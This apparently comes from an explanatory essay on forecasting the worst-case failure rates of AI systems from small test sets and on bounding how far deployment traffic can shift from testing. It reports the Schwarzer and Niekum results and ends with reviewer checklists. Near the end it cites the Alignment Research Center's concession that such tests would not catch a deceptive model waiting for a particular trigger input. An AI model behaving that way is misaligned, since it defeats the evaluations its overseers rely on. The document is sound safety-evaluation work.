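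### Forecasting the worst case

In 2025 Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast the worst case in deployment from a small test set, which some developers would rather know than how often failures occur. They give every test input a continuous risk score, such as the probability of a harmful reply, and measure how quickly inputs become rarer as the score rises. The highest scores often lie close to a straight line on a log scale, and they extend this line to the much rarer inputs that deployment will contain.

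In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum prove that a small divergence does not protect such a forecast. They show (Proposition 5) that for any gap D and any limit on KL and Wasserstein distance, however small, there are two distributions for every large enough N that stay within the limit but whose one-in-N scores differ by at least D. The proof uses the construction described at the start, in which a fraction 2/N of deployment has its scores shifted up by ln N + D.

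In the earlier example of N = 10⁶ and D = 5, KL(Q‖P) is at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ nats. The Wasserstein distance is at most 2(ln N + D)/N, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, because only two cases in a million move, and each moves by 18.8. Yet one deployment case in a million exceeds a score that only about one test case in 298 million would exceed. A sample of 100,000 deployment cases would contain no cases from the shifted part 82% of the time.

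Even under the proposition, a sufficiently pessimistic forecast would still be safe. Schwarzer and Niekum also identify assumptions that help. If scores exceed each high threshold at most ρ times as often in deployment as in testing, the one-in-N score in deployment is no higher than the one-in-ρN score in testing. With ρ = 10, a developer expecting a million requests would forecast for ten million. Assuming a cap on how far any single score can move also helps, since it limits the gap directly.

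Forecasts can be too low even without any shift, because a small test set can miss a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset and scored each by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend with model size.

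They train the model to be more predictable. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large mock deployment, forecast the second from the first, and use the forecast error as the training loss. They also block any update signal that would raise a risk score, so that the model doesn't become predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. In a gridworld with rare traps, the factor was 14, about the same as for ordinary reward training.

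In the first attempt on the toxic prompts, the researchers limited KL divergence from the original model at the first generated token, where it stayed below 0.6 nats. But that token only opened a block of hidden reasoning. At the first token of the actual reply, the divergence was between 6.8 and 14.8 nats, and most of the replies they checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version with the penalty in the right place kept the models usable and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little under half.

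This method is a promising way to make small tests more informative, but it produces a forecast, not a bound. In the password game, it worked when test and deployment prompts differed, but only when training could sample from both. The largest model trained had eight billion parameters.

### Grounds for an upper bound

An upper bound on a divergence has to come from knowledge of how deployment cases arise. Four kinds of knowledge can supply one.

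Developers sometimes control which inputs the system receives. Suppose they test it on a random sample of a company's archive and deploy it only on records that pass a filter. If the filter admits 20% of the archive, no record is more than five times as common in deployment as in the archive, even if the filter disproportionately admits records on which the system fails. The density ratio is therefore at most five, which also bounds KL(Q‖P) and chi-squared.

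A cap on traffic from new sources bounds total variation. It also bounds KL(P‖Q) if the new requests displace ordinary ones at random. It does not bound KL(Q‖P). The cap has to apply to the share of traffic, not the count. A quota of 1,000 unverified requests a day is 0.1% of traffic on a day with a million requests, but about 0.2% on a holiday when ordinary traffic halves.

When the sampling rule is known, developers can compute the density ratio directly. Suppose the tests are 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% medical requests, and quotas fix the deployment mix at 60%, 30% and 10%. If the distribution of requests within each group stays the same, the largest ratio is 1.2, total variation is 0.1, chi-squared is 0.07 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.040 nats. Reporting only the KL figure would discard most of this information, since 0.040 nats by itself allows a failure rate of 0.5%.

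Retraining and retesting on recent data brings P closer to Q, but it doesn't bound the distance between them unless there is a limit on how fast traffic changes. If total variation grows by at most 0.0005 a day and the test data are never more than a week old, the total variation between P and Q is at most 0.0035. Samples can't confirm that daily limit, so this is the weakest of the four grounds for assuming a bound. Each retrained model also needs its own value of p.

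| Ground | What it bounds | Limit on q in these examples, for p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that admits 20% of the tested pool | Density ratio, KL(Q‖P), chi-squared | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| New sources capped at 0.1% of traffic | Total variation, KL(P‖Q) | 0.001 |
| Known shares of unchanged groups | Every divergence built from the density ratio | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Weekly retraining, with limited daily drift | Total variation | 0.0035 |

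Developers can also widen the test distribution. If a new source makes up at most 0.1% of deployment, and developers can sample it and give it 1% of the test set, no case is more than about 1.01 times as common in deployment as in testing. This cap on the ratio replaces the total variation limit of 0.001. When nobody can sample the real source, the Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to ordinary inputs or treating a red team's method of writing attacks as a distribution. It concedes that neither would catch a deceptive model waiting for a particular input that the testers don't know about or can't produce.

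### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can test a divergence claim with five questions. For example, a safety argument might state that "the KL divergence between testing and deployment is below 0.01 nats" for a system with p = 10⁻⁶ and a tolerated failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

1. Which distribution comes first? With deployment first, 0.01 nats allows a failure rate of up to 0.0016. With testing first, it allows 0.01.
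2. Which variables does the figure cover? A divergence between requests misses changes in the right answers, one between broad categories is only a lower bound, and one at the first token may miss the whole reply.
3. Is it per case or for the whole deployment? KL adds up over independent requests, so 0.01 nats per request becomes 10,000 nats over a million requests. The failure event has to match. A system that fails once in a million requests has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million.
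4. Did someone estimate the figure or guarantee it? If it came from samples of requests, the reviewer should ask which filter, cap or sampling rule enforces it, and whether anyone has measured q on live traffic.
5. Is the budget small beside the tolerated failure rate? For a tolerated rate q, a limit on KL(Q‖P) is small enough if it is below q ln(q/p) − q + p. Here that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, so the stated budget is about 700 times too large, and the argument fails even with good answers to the other four questions.
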